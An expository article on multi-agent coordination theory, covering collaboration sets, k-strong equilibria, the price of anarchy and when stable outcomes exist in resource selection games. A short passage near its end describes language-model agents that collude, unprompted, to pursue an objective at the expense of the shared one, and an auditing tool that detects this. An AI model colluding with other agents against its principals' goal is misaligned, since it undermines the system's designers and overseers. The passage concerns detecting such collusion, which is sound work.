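# Which agents may coordinate with which, and how that changes what a group of agents can achieve

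## Agents, stable outcomes and the collaboration set

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers whose separate choices combine into one result. Examples include cars on a road network, warehouse robots, firms in a supply chain and programs that share a bank of servers. Engineers usually control these systems either by having a central controller pick every action or by letting each component pick its own. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two. Central control steers the system more directly but needs more communication and computation, while fully local control needs less of both but cannot always produce the behaviour the designer wants. Newer communication technology makes a middle course practical, in which some components coordinate with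 some others. Cars in a platoon can plan together, as can surveillance drones within radio range of one another. The designer can then choose which components may coordinate with which, and this choice affects how good a result the designer can count on.

### Joint actions, welfare and best responses

An *agent* is anything that chooses an action, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. A *joint action* $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ lists the actions that all $n$ agents choose. *Welfare*, $W(a)$, is a number that measures how good the joint action is for the system as a whole. Suppose two guards each choose the east gate or the west gate, and welfare is the number of gates with a guard. Then (east, east) has welfare 1 and (east, west) has welfare 2.

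The best joint action is easy to see with two guards, but twenty agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions. Ferguson and colleagues note that finding the best one is in some cases NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large instance. A designer who found it would still need the authority to impose it on every agent. So designers often let the agents make improvements themselves, starting from their current actions. An agent's *best response* is the action that does best while all the other agents keep their actions fixed. If the first guard is at the east gate, the second guard's best response is the west gate.

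Agents who keep making best responses may reach a point where none of them wants to change strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the standard definition of such a point, now called a *Nash equilibrium*. It is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may randomise among their actions. Without randomising, some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have none.

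A Nash equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another possible outcome would. In one of Nash's examples, two players have two actions each. Both earn 1 if both pick their first action, and both earn 0 in every other case. If both are playing their second action, a player who switches alone still earns 0, so neither has a reason to switch, even though both would earn 1 if they switched together. Nash's theory rules out a joint switch by assuming that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

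*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. An agent that changes its action alone lowers the common score from 0 to $-P$, but two agents that change together raise it to $K$. Staying at 0 is a Nash equilibrium for any positive $P$, however large $K$ is, so a Nash equilibrium can fall short of the best achievable score by any amount.

### Agents that want the same thing

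Those two examples are *common-interest games*, in which every agent tries to raise the same number, so no agent can gain at another's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two people who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences and are rivals, while two team-mates who win the prize together or not at all have identical preferences. Two humans rarely share exactly the same objectives. A designer can much more easily give two robots or two AI systems exactly the same goal, which is why so much of the engineering work assumes a shared goal.

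The assumption is also useful because it rules out conflict among the agents, so any remaining shortfall comes from limits on which agents can coordinate.

### When groups can move too

Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, introduced an equilibrium that survives moves by groups. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restated it compactly. A joint action is a *strong equilibrium* if no group of players can change their actions so that every member gains while everyone outside the group plays as before. Aumann wanted the concept to formally describe a steady state in games that the same players repeat endlessly, because players would tend to drift away from any arrangement that some group could improve on for all its members.

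In Nash's example, the good outcome passes the test, but the bad one fails because the two players can move from 0 to 1 together. In other games, no outcome passes. Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. A firm that undercuts alone earns 3 and leaves its rival with 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to set low prices, and it is not strong, because both gain if they raise prices together. High prices do not last either, because each firm would then undercut the other. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong price of anarchy*, remark that most games have no strong equilibrium.

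Andelman and colleagues also limit group size, because the ability to coordinate is often limited in practice. A *k-strong equilibrium* is an outcome that no group of up to $k$ agents can improve on. With $k=1$ it is a Nash equilibrium, and with $k=n$ it is Aumann's strong equilibrium. Increasing $k$ adds conditions without removing any, so the set of $k$-strong equilibria shrinks or stays the same.

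Authors differ over what counts as an improvement for a group. Suppose two agents could make a joint move that gives one of them 5 more and the other 1 less. Under Aumann's test, this move doesn't count as an improvement, because one member loses. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) describes a stricter notion of stability, which allows payments between players. The move raises the group's total by 4, so the winner could compensate the loser, and the outcome is unstable under this notion. If the second agent instead neither gains nor loses, the move still doesn't count under Aumann's test, but the outcome is not a *super strong equilibrium*, which requires that no group can help one member without harming another. In a common-interest game, all members receive the same payoff, so a move that helps one helps all, and the definitions coincide.

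### The price of anarchy

Comparing designs requires a measure of how bad a stable outcome can be. The usual one comes from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's *Worst-case equilibria* (2009; first presented at a conference in 1999), which divides the value of the worst Nash equilibrium by that of the best possible outcome. Papadimitriou later named this ratio the *price of anarchy*. The same ratio can be defined for any other kind of stable outcome, and using the worst k-strong equilibrium in place of the worst Nash equilibrium gives the k-strong price of anarchy.

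The ratio has two conventions that are easy to confuse. When it measures a cost, such as delay, the worst stable outcome is at least as large as the best possible one, so the price of anarchy is 1 or more. If drivers settle into a pattern with 30 minutes of delay when 20 was possible, the ratio is 1.5. When it measures welfare, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. A fleet that settles on covering 60 sites when it could have covered 100 has a ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 1 is perfect in both conventions, so improvement lowers the ratio for cost and raises it for welfare.

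*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives well-known bounds on both delay and welfare. In congestion games, where agents choose resources such as roads and each road's delay grows linearly with its number of users, the total delay at a Nash equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum. In a broad family of welfare games, which includes competing firms choosing where to build facilities, the total welfare at a Nash equilibrium is at least 1/2 of the maximum. These bounds describe the worst case in each class of games, so a particular road network may do far better.

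*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier work that, perhaps surprisingly, the 5/2 rises to 3 if drivers stop being selfish and each tries to minimise everyone's total delay. Even the best objective a designer could give drivers who decide alone lowers the figure only to about 2.012. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from agents deciding one at a time, and that better goals alone cannot remove it. This is the best argument for designing which groups are permitted.

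### The collaboration set and the designer's two decisions

According to Ferguson and colleagues, an operator who wants agents to collaborate has to decide which groups can coordinate their actions and how those groups make their choices.

The *collaboration set* is the list of groups of agents that can choose their actions together. In symbols it is $\mathcal{C}\subseteq 2^N$, where $N$ is the set of all agents and $2^N$ is the set of all groups they could form. Three agents can form seven non-empty groups: three singles, three pairs and the trio. A designer might permit only the singles and the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so that agent 2 can plan with agent 1 or agent 3, but agents 1 and 3 never plan together. Control is fully distributed if the set contains only singles, and fully centralised if it contains the group of all agents. Between these extremes, the permitted groups may depend on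 communication links, distance or a cap on group size.

As for how a group chooses, the natural rule is the *group best response*. The group $\Gamma$ looks at what everybody outside it is doing, $a_{-\Gamma}$, and picks the combination of its own members' actions that makes welfare highest:

$$a_\Gamma \in \arg\max_{a'_\Gamma} W(a'_\Gamma, a_{-\Gamma}).$$

If several combinations of actions tie for best, the group keeps its current combination if it is one of them and otherwise picks one of them at random. A designer may also give groups an objective other than welfare if that leads them to better outcomes.

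Together the two decisions fix which outcomes are stable. A joint action $a$ is stable for the collaboration set $\mathcal{C}$ if no permitted group can raise welfare by changing its own part:

$$W(a)\ \ge\ W(a'_\Gamma, a_{-\Gamma})\quad\text{for every }\Gamma\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every }a'_\Gamma .$$

Adding a group to the collaboration set adds a test that stable outcomes must pass, so in a common-interest game, letting more groups coordinate can never make the worst stable outcome worse. If the set already includes the pair {1, 2}, adding {1} and {2} makes no difference when all agents share one goal, because the pair can already make any change that one member could make alone, with the other member keeping its action the same. Adding them does make a difference under Aumann's test with separate payoffs, where a pair moves only if both members gain.

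### A two-agent example

Two robots watch over three rooms. Rooms $r_1$ and $r_2$ are worth 1 each, and room $r_3$ is worth 0. A covered room counts once, even if both robots cover it. Robot 1 can cover $r_1$ or $r_2$, and robot 2 can cover $r_1$ or $r_3$, so there are four joint actions.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Welfare | Can one robot alone raise it? | Can the pair raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
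| $r_1$ | $r_1$ | 1 | Yes, robot 1 moves to $r_2$ | Yes |
| $r_1$ | $r_3$ | 1 | No | Yes, to $(r_2, r_1)$ |
| $r_2$ | $r_3$ | 1 | Yes, robot 2 moves to $r_1$ | Yes |
| $r_2$ | $r_1$ | 2 | No | No |

At $(r_1, r_3)$ robot 1 occupies the only valuable room that robot 2 can reach. If robot 1 moves to $r_2$, it swaps one room worth 1 for another, and if robot 2 moves to $r_1$, it duplicates robot 1's work. Welfare stays at 1 in both cases, so the outcome is stable when the collaboration set contains only the single robots, and the price of anarchy is 1/2. If the set also includes the pair, the robots can move together to $(r_2, r_1)$, where welfare is 2. This is then the only stable outcome, so the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1. The example is a worst case for single agents, since *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) cites 1/2 as the known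 guarantee for covering problems in general.

The trap can occur without ties. In the original example, robot 1 loses nothing by moving to $r_2$, and robot 2 would then move to $r_1$, ending the trap. But if $r_1$ is worth 1.1, $r_2$ is worth 1 and $r_3$ is worth 0.1, welfare at $(r_1, r_3)$ is 1.2. It falls to 1.1 if either robot moves alone and rises to 2.1 if both move together. The ratio of 1.2 to 2.1 is about 0.57, and it approaches 1/2 as the extra 0.1 in $r_1$ and $r_3$ shrinks to zero.

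In this version, the outcome also depends on which robot moves first. Suppose both robots start in $r_1$. If robot 1 moves first, it goes to $r_2$ and the system reaches 2.1. If robot 2 moves first, it goes to $r_3$ for the extra 0.1, and the system is stuck at 1.2. The price of anarchy is based on the worse outcome, which a designer who wants a guarantee has to plan for.

### Three meanings of "coalition"

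Authors in this field use "coalition" for at least three different things, and results about one often fail for another.

The groups in a collaboration set are coalitions in the sense used by Aumann and by Ferguson and colleagues, meaning that their members *may change their actions together*. Membership only gives agents this permission. An agent can belong to several coalitions, and it can still move alone if the collaboration set allows it. Ferguson and colleagues add that coalitions form because agents can do more to alter the system's behaviour together, not because they like being members.

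In research on collusion, the word refers to a group that *acts permanently as one player*. In *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, each coalition behaves like a single player who controls all its participants' traffic. Andelman and colleagues describe related work that begins with a fixed division of the agents into groups, each of which maximises its members' combined payoff. If all agents share one goal, a permanent group chooses just as a permitted group with the same members would. If agents have separate goals, the two kinds of group affect stability differently. Permitting a group to coordinate adds group tests for stability while keeping the test of whether each member could do better on its own. Making the group permanent replaces that individual test, so outcomes can become stable that were not stable before. Some of them are worse for the system, and Andelman and colleagues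 report that the damage can be arbitrarily large.

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is a group that *shares a payoff*. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) traces this usage to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work of 1944. A function $v$ assigns each group $S$ a single number $v(S)$, the total it can produce, and individual actions are not modelled. The remaining question is how to divide the total. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026), for example, divides $v(S)$ by the Shapley value, which gives each member its average contribution to the group. Another answer is the *core*, the set of divisions under which no permitted group could do better by leaving. Nash assumed that an umpire would enforce coalitions in cooperative games, whereas a group in a collaboration set needs no enforcement when its members all want the same thing.

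With the original room values, robot 1 alone can produce 1, robot 2 alone can produce 1 by taking $r_1$, and together they can produce 2. Permission to move together doubles the guarantee, even though the payoff-sharing account shows no gain from joining up, since the pair's value is just the sum of its members' values. The two results differ because $v$ usually leaves out what agents outside the group are doing. Robot 2 is worth 1 on its own only if robot 1 is not already in $r_1$.

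## Listing which groups can coordinate

To write down a collaboration set, a designer starts with whatever stops agents from planning together. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2019), in *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures*, describe three kinds of obstacle. Agents may be too numerous or not know one another well enough to act in unison. They may have no private channel. Or there may be an institutional barrier, as when two nations refuse to deal with each other because of an old enmity. The designer then has to turn the obstacle into a rule that determines whether any given group of agents is in the set.

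In this example, five robots are on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each is named after its position. A radio with range 1 reaches only adjacent robots. The robots can form $2^5-1=31$ non-empty groups: 5 singles, 10 pairs, 10 trios, 5 groups of four and 1 group of all five. Each rule below permits some of these groups.

### Pairs

The simplest rule lets two agents plan together if they have a direct link. A *communication graph* shows agents as points and links as lines between them. If $E$ is the set of links, Ferguson and colleagues define the collaboration set as

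$$\mathcal{C}=\{\{i,j\} : \{i,j\}\in E\}.$$

At range 1 the robots have four linked pairs: {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. An agent with no links is in no pair, so the designer has to list it as a group of one, or the stability test does not check its action.

Links can represent shared constraints rather than radio connections. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2025), in *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, give the example of smart-home devices that must agree on a schedule. Two devices are neighbours if some constraint involves both of them, and neighbours can pair up to change their settings together. Leaving out the other pairs doesn't make the result worse here, because two devices with no constraint in common can do just as well by changing separately.

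A looser rule permits any two agents to meet, one pair at a time, which gives the five robots 10 pairs. *Discrete Partitioning and Coverage Control for Gossiping Robots* (Durham, Carli and colleagues, 2010) describes a system close to this. The robots divide a building into territories and try to shorten the average distance from a random point to the robot responsible for it. Each robot travels to a random spot in its own territory, waits there and then picks another. When two robots come within radio range, they pool their territories and split the total in the best way they can find. In a simulation with four robots, nine of these exchanges cut the average distance from 2.34 to 1.74 metres. The process ends when no two robots with adjoining territories can improve the division.

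Few of these robots are in range of each other at any one moment, but as they move, every adjoining pair eventually comes within range. A list based on the radio links at one moment would therefore leave out groups that can coordinate.

### One radio network, several lists

For groups of three or more agents, the radio range alone no longer determines which can coordinate. At range 1, robots 0 and 2 cannot hear each other, but robot 1 hears both. Whether {0, 1, 2} counts as a group depends on whether all members must hear each other and on who may relay messages.

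The strictest rule requires all members to be within distance $d$ of each other. With $\rho(i,j)$ for the distance between two agents, Ferguson and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{C}=\{\Gamma\subseteq N : \rho(i,j)\le d \text{ for all } i,j\in\Gamma\}.$$

This rule suits drones that broadcast their own plans but never forward each other's. At range 1 it permits the 5 single drones and the 4 linked pairs, and range 2 adds 3 pairs and 3 trios.

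A *clique* is a set of agents in which every two have a direct link. *Considerate Equilibrium* (Hoefer, Penn and colleagues, 2011) uses cliques in a social network as the permitted groups, on the grounds that strangers cannot find and agree on a joint move. If agents have a link exactly when they are within distance $d$, the cliques are the groups from the distance rule. The two rules give different groups if a wall blocks the link between robots 1 and 2, because {1, 2} still passes the distance test but is no longer a clique. A network can have very many cliques. If all five robots hear each other, all 31 groups are cliques.

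A third rule allows any group in which one member can hear all the others. Rachmut and colleagues describe algorithms of this type, in which a monitoring agent picks a group of nearby agents, gathers their information and chooses actions for them all. The designer sets the maximum group size and the maximum distance from the monitoring agent. At range 1, this rule adds the trios {0, 1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} to the 9 groups above.

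If every member may relay messages, the permitted groups are the *connected sets*, in which a path of links within the group joins any two members. *Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2016) takes this definition from Myerson's 1977 work. Its examples include households that buy energy with friends and relatives, and emergency responders who can reach one another only by certain routes. At range 1, the connected sets are the 15 unbroken runs of robots, from the 5 single robots up to the whole fleet. The group {0, 2} is not connected because messages between its members must pass through robot 1, which is not in the group.

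If outsiders may also relay messages, any group in a connected network can talk, so all 31 groups are on the list. However, Caskurlu and colleagues point out that an agent on the path may refuse to pass on an offer that would harm it. Agents have this reason to refuse when they have separate goals rather than one shared goal, and in that case the path should pass only through members of the group.

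| Rule | Groups at range 1 | Groups at range 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs only | 4 | 7 |
| Every member hears every other (singles included) | 9 | 15 |
| One member hears all the others | 12 | 25 |
| Members may relay | 15 | 26 |
| Anyone may relay | 31 | 31 |

The number of groups on a list is a poor guide to how much coordination the list allows. Permitting every group of one or two robots, however far apart, also gives 15 groups, but none has more than two members. The 15 connected sets at range 1 include the whole fleet. A designer who allows unlimited relaying in a connected network has therefore chosen central control, perhaps without meaning to, and may want to cap the group size too.

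A coordinator can also substitute for a stronger radio. When all agents share a goal, subgroups are redundant, so only the largest groups matter. These are the same three trios whether one member must hear the others at range 1 or all members must hear each other at range 2.

The number of connected sets depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of links. Five robots joined in a row by four links have 15 connected sets, but if the four links instead join one hub robot to each of the others, there are 20. The gap widens quickly with size. Fifty robots in a row have 1,275 connected sets, while Bistaffa and colleagues put the number at about 150 billion for 50 agents in the simplest type of network they tested.

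Agents that can move may also change which groups can coordinate, to their own advantage. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026) models political parties that choose positions on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. Two parties can negotiate directly if they are within distance $d$ of each other, and a party between them can mediate if they are not. The parties want bargaining power after the election, so they avoid positions that would leave them unable to negotiate. With four parties, the only symmetric equilibrium puts two at $(1-d)/2$ and two at $(1+d)/2$, exactly $d$ apart. Reducing $d$ therefore brings the parties closer together instead of breaking up their coalitions.

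### Teams, hierarchies, lines and circles

Other lists come from an organisation chart or from the order in which agents stand.

A *partition* puts each agent in exactly one group, such as {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}. In *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025), for example, players can talk within their own group but have to guess what the other groups will do. Hoefer and colleagues observe that a social network made up of separate cliques also forms a partition. There are 52 ways to partition five robots, but only 16 keep every team connected at range 1, one for each way of cutting some, all or none of the four links.

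A *laminar structure* allows groups inside groups. If two groups $c_1$ and $c_2$ share a member, then $c_1\subseteq c_2$ or $c_2\subseteq c_1$. Armies, ministries, universities and companies have this structure. The robots could have the two teams above, the five singles, the pair {3, 4} and the whole fleet. These 9 groups are the most that a laminar structure on five agents can have, and the maximum for $n$ agents is $2n-1$.

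In a *line* structure, which Caskurlu and colleagues call contiguous, the agents can be ordered so that each group is an unbroken run. Their examples are neighbours on a street, people in a queue and parties on a political spectrum. There are at most $n(n+1)/2$ such groups for $n$ agents, or 15 for five agents. For the robots, these are the connected sets at range 1. Groups may partly overlap, as {0, 1} and {1, 2} do, which a laminar structure does not allow.

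In a *circle* structure, each group consists of everyone inside a circle centred on one of its members. The radius could be the range of a wireless signal, or a party leader's tolerance of other views. With the robots at their fixed positions, circles of all sizes produce 13 groups. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} are missing, because a circle around robot 1 that reaches robot 2 also includes robot 0, and a circle around robot 2 that reaches either neighbour reaches both. The monitoring-agent rule doesn't exclude pairs in this way, because a monitoring agent can leave out agents who are in range.

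### How the families nest

Caskurlu and colleagues prove that these families of lists fit inside one another:

$$\text{single agents}\subseteq\text{partition}\subseteq\text{laminar}\subseteq\text{line}\subseteq\text{circle}.$$

The first two steps follow from the definitions. A list of single agents is a partition into groups of one, and the groups in a partition never overlap, so they satisfy the laminar condition.

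We can arrange the agents in a laminar list on a line so that every group is an unbroken run. We first set aside the group of all agents, which is an unbroken run in any order. We then choose a group that no remaining group contains, put its members in adjacent places, and put everyone else after them. No remaining group has members both inside and outside this block, so we can repeat these steps within the block and among the rest.

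To get from line to circle, the proof changes the agents' spacing so that the gap after each group is longer than the group itself. A circle centred on the group's last member can then reach back to its first member without touching the next agent. (The printed proof centres the circle on the first member, which seems to be a slip, since that circle can include agents further back.) Positions 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 would give the five robots all 15 runs. The theorem therefore shows that *some* placement fits the list, which does not help a designer whose robots must stay evenly spaced.

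Small examples show that each family is larger than the one before:

- {1, 2} is a partition of two agents but not a list of singles.
- {1} and {1, 2} form a laminar structure but not a partition.
- {1, 2} and {2, 3} fit on a line but are not laminar.
- Four agents at the corners of a square, each with a circle that reaches the two nearest corners, have four groups of three. No line can hold all four groups.

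With three or more agents, the any-pair rule lies outside the chain, because a circle around one of the two agents who are farthest apart cannot reach the other without including every other agent. Since the families are nested, if every line structure has a stable outcome in a given type of game, so does every laminar structure and every partition. A partition with no stable outcome would rule out a general guarantee for all the wider families.

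### When the list is wrong

A list can include groups that cannot agree in time. The system then settles on an outcome that a listed group could have improved. Rachmut and colleagues describe how this happens in an older algorithm, where agents ask one another to commit to a group and may accept only while a randomly set timer is running. If the timers do not suit the message delays, the agents keep rejecting each other's requests. Rachmut and colleagues propose an algorithm that pairs agents using a random ordering, which it reshuffles each round so that every neighbouring pair eventually gets a turn. In simulations of dense problems with 50 agents, it settled faster under the longest delays than a standard pairing algorithm did without delays.

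Good links do not guarantee agreement either. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked language-model agents to settle on a number that none of them had a stake in. Every agent could message every other, so all the radio rules above except the pairs-only rule would list the full group. Agreement was still unreliable, even without saboteurs, and became less reliable as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts and stalling. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), networks of 36 agents running open-source models reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). That figure includes games in which the agents could not communicate, so it understates what linked agents can do. Two of the models matched or beat human players in one type of network with global communication. A group should go on the list only if its members can reach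 agreement before they have to act, and a map of the links cannot show whether they can.

The opposite mistake is to leave out groups that do coordinate. The system then keeps moving away from outcomes that should be stable according to the list. Ferguson and colleagues contrast self-driving cars in platoons, which engineers design as groups, with taxi and Uber drivers who collude to influence supply and prices. An unlisted group does not harm the guarantee if all agents share the designer's goal, but the guarantee may fail if the group's members have a different goal. *Colosseum* (2026) provides a way to look for such groups among language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate. It measures from the agents' actions how far a coalition pursues another objective at the expense of the shared one, and uses a language model to check their messages for signs of collusion. The audit also covers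 unprompted collusion, which a designer could not find by reading the agents' instructions.

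## Checking that a stable outcome exists

The price of anarchy is undefined if no outcome is stable. A designer who has listed the permitted groups therefore needs to check that at least one joint action passes every group's test. This depends first on whether the agents share a goal.

### Agents with one goal

If all agents share a goal, a stable outcome always exists, because the best joint action $a^{\text{opt}}$ is one. Whatever a group does produces another joint action, and no joint action has higher welfare:

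$$W(a^{\text{opt}})\ \ge\ W(a'_\Gamma, a^{\text{opt}}_{-\Gamma})\quad\text{for every group }\Gamma\text{ and every }a'_\Gamma .$$

Ferguson and colleagues give this proof for groups of up to $k$ agents, but it doesn't use the size or shape of the groups, so it holds for any collaboration set.

The agents can also reach a stable outcome without knowing the best one. A group changes its actions only if welfare strictly rises, so the system never returns to a joint action it has left, and there are finitely many joint actions. If the next group to revise is picked at random, with every permitted group having a positive probability of being picked, the system reaches a stable outcome with probability 1.

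### Three agents and two machines

Neither guarantee holds when agents have their own costs. The standard test case is the *resource selection game*, in which each agent picks one resource, such as a machine or a road, and its cost rises with the number of agents using that resource. Feldman and Tennenholtz, in *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*, give a very small example of this failure. Three agents choose between two identical machines, and each agent's cost equals the number of agents on its machine. A group moves if at least one member gains and none loses.

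If all three agents use the same machine, each has a cost of 3, and any two of them can lower their costs by using different machines. In every other arrangement, two agents share a machine and have a cost of 2 each, while the third has a cost of 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share. If agent 1 joins agent 3, agent 1's cost stays at 2 and agent 2's falls to 1, so the pair {1, 2} will make this move if it is allowed to coordinate. Agent 3's cost rises from 1 to 2, but this doesn't prevent the move because agent 3 is not in the group.

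So an outcome can be stable only if the two agents who share a machine are not a permitted pair. If the designer permits {1, 2} and {2, 3}, it is stable for agents 1 and 3 to share a machine and for agent 2 to have its own. Agent 1 could do better only by having a machine to itself, but then agent 2 would have to join agent 3 and do worse. The same reasoning applies to agent 3. If the designer also permits {1, 3}, any two agents who share a machine can make one of them better off without making the other worse off, so no outcome is stable.

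The five robots at positions 0 to 4 can run into the same problem if they share two identical chargers and only linked pairs can coordinate. The most even split puts three robots on one charger and two on the other, and it is stable only if no two of the three are linked. At radio range 1, robots 0, 2 and 4 can share a charger because none of them are linked. At range 2, any three robots include a linked pair, so no three-two split is stable. Less even splits are also unstable, because two linked robots on the more crowded charger both gain if one of them moves to the other charger, so no stable outcome exists at range 2.

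Adding a sixth robot would restore stability. With three robots on each charger, any change in the numbers puts at least one of the robots that moved on a charger with four or more users, so no group of any size can help one member without harming another.

### What counts as a reason to move

These failures occur because agents help their partners even when they gain nothing themselves. Aumann's test lets a group deviate only if every member gains. Feldman and Tennenholtz note from earlier work that, under this test, every resource selection game has a stable outcome, whichever groups the designer permits. In the three-agent game, two agents who share a machine cannot both get their cost below 2, so the pair does not deviate.

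A designer can't safely rely on this, since an agent who loses nothing by helping has no reason to refuse. Two agents who share a machine every day could also take turns moving, so that both gain over time. Feldman and Tennenholtz report that when the same agents play repeatedly, a stable outcome may not exist even under Aumann's test. Dividing the agents into separate teams guarantees a stable outcome if every team has at most two members, or if every team has at least two.

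The guarantee of a stable outcome can fail when a lone agent faces a team of three. Suppose the four agents share two machines for three rounds, and each agent's cost per round is 1, 5 or 6 when its machine has one, two or three users. If they split evenly every round, each agent's total cost is 15. The team can reduce each member's total to 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 if its members take turns using one machine alone while the other two share the second machine with the lone agent.

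Other definitions make stability harder to achieve. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) requires that no group of $k$ agents can make a joint change that benefits any member, even at the other members' expense. Fewer outcomes meet this requirement as $k$ grows. In one of the paper's examples, a suspect benefits only if every witness backs down, which harms the witnesses. The outcome in which all the witnesses stand firm is stable against any group that leaves out one player, because a group that includes the suspect must leave out a witness. It is not stable against the group of all players, which could have every witness back down. It would still pass Aumann's test, since the witnesses would refuse to back down. The stricter definition would suit a designer who suspects that one member could dictate what the whole group does.

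### Which structures always have a stable outcome

Caskurlu and colleagues work out which of their families of lists guarantee a stable outcome in resource selection games with strictly rising costs. As in the three-agent example, a group moves if one member gains and none loses. In the table, "yes" means that every game of this type has a stable outcome for every list in the family, and "no" means that at least one combination of game and list has none.

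| Permitted groups | Any machines | Two machines | Identical machines | Two identical machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laminar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Line | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circle | No | No | No | No |

Feldman and Tennenholtz proved the partition results for two machines and for identical machines. *Partition equilibrium always exists in resource selection games* (Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate, 2013) extended them to any machines and showed that the same outcome can also be a Nash equilibrium. Caskurlu and colleagues proved the other results. The any-pair rule is outside these families, and the three-agent example shows that it doesn't guarantee a stable outcome in any column.

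**Line structures on identical machines.** The proof for this case also gives the designer a way to find a stable outcome. The designer numbers the agents in order along the line and assigns them to the machines in turn, starting again at the first machine after reaching the last. The numbers of users then differ by at most one. A machine is *high* if its users have the highest cost of any agents, and *low* if one more user would raise its cost to that level. Every permitted group is an unbroken run of agents, so it has at most one more member on any high machine than on any low one.

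This prevents the group from gaining. Suppose it tries to relieve a high machine by filling up a low one on which it has $s$ members. Those $s$ members must leave, because their cost would rise if they stayed. Filling the low machine then takes $s+1$ members from the high machine. The group has at most $s+1$ members there, so all of them must go, leaving none behind to pay the lower cost. They still pay the high cost on their new machine, and the $s$ members who replace them still pay the low cost. Caskurlu and colleagues extend the count to moves that involve several machines at once.

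Dealing the five robots alternately between the two chargers puts 0, 2 and 4 on one and 1 and 3 on the other. This assignment is stable when all 15 unbroken runs of robots, including the whole fleet, may coordinate, but no assignment is stable when the 7 linked pairs at range 2 may coordinate instead. Whether a stable assignment exists therefore depends more on which groups may coordinate than on how many.

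For line structures on two different machines, a counterexample needs only six agents. The first machine costs each user 1, 2 or 4 when it has one, two or three users, and more than 4 when it has four. The second costs each user 1, 2, 3 or 4 when it has one, two, three or four users. The designer permits single agents, the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and the teams {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}.

Some agent can gain by moving alone unless the first machine has two or three users. If it has two, the four agents on the second machine include both members of some pair. One of them can move to the first machine and still pay 4, while the other's cost falls from 4 to 3. If the first machine has three users, any pair with both members there can gain by separating in the same way, so a stable outcome would need one agent from each pair on that machine, including either agent 3 or agent 4. If agent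 3 is there, the team {1, 2, 3} has two members on the first machine and one on the second. When all three switch machines, the first two still pay 4 and the other pays 2 instead of 3. If agent 4 is there, the other team can gain in the same way, so no outcome is stable.

The pair {3, 4} is the only permitted group of two or more that includes agents from both teams. Without it, the list is laminar, and putting agents 1 and 5 on the first machine and everyone else on the second is stable. A single cross-team link can therefore determine whether a stable outcome exists.

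**Circle structures** may have no stable outcome, even with five agents on two identical machines. In the counterexample, the group {2, 3, 4, 5} can improve on any 3–2 split unless agent 1 is on the machine with three users, and {1, 2, 3, 5} can do so unless agent 4 is on that machine. A stable split would therefore need agents 1 and 4 there, along with agent 2, 3 or 5. But {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {4, 5} are also permitted groups, so two of the three users always form a permitted pair and gain by separating.

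### When the top level of a hierarchy removes stability

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that a laminar structure always has a stable outcome. Caskurlu and colleagues disproved this with an example of 14,052 agents and 2,001 machines (one large, 1,000 medium and 1,000 small). The permitted groups are the single agents, six teams of 2,342 agents and the group of all agents.

If no agent can gain alone, exactly 1,000 machines are high and 1,001 are low. Among the low machines, the large one has the highest cost and the small ones have the lowest. But if the large machine loses one more user, its cost falls below theirs. The group of all agents can therefore help some members without hurting the rest whenever a rearrangement removes that user from the large machine. To rule that out, the large machine must be low and at least 993 of the high machines must be small.

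The teams' tests conflict with this requirement. The 993 small machines have seven users each, or 6,951 in total, so at least one of the six teams has 1,159 or more members on them, and two of these members must share a machine. Their team can then gain unless it also has at least two members on every low machine that is medium or large. If it had no members on such a machine, one of the two could move there at the same cost and lower the other's cost. If it had one member there, the two could swap places with that member, who would then have a lower cost. There are at least 994 such machines, so the team would need at least 1,988 more members on them, or at least 3,147 in total, but it has only 2,342.

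Anshelevich and colleagues proved that a stable outcome always exists when only single agents and separate teams can act, so this example has none because the group of all agents can also act. Adding a top level to a hierarchy can therefore remove every stable outcome when agents have separate costs. The example does not show how common such failures are, or whether they occur in smaller systems.

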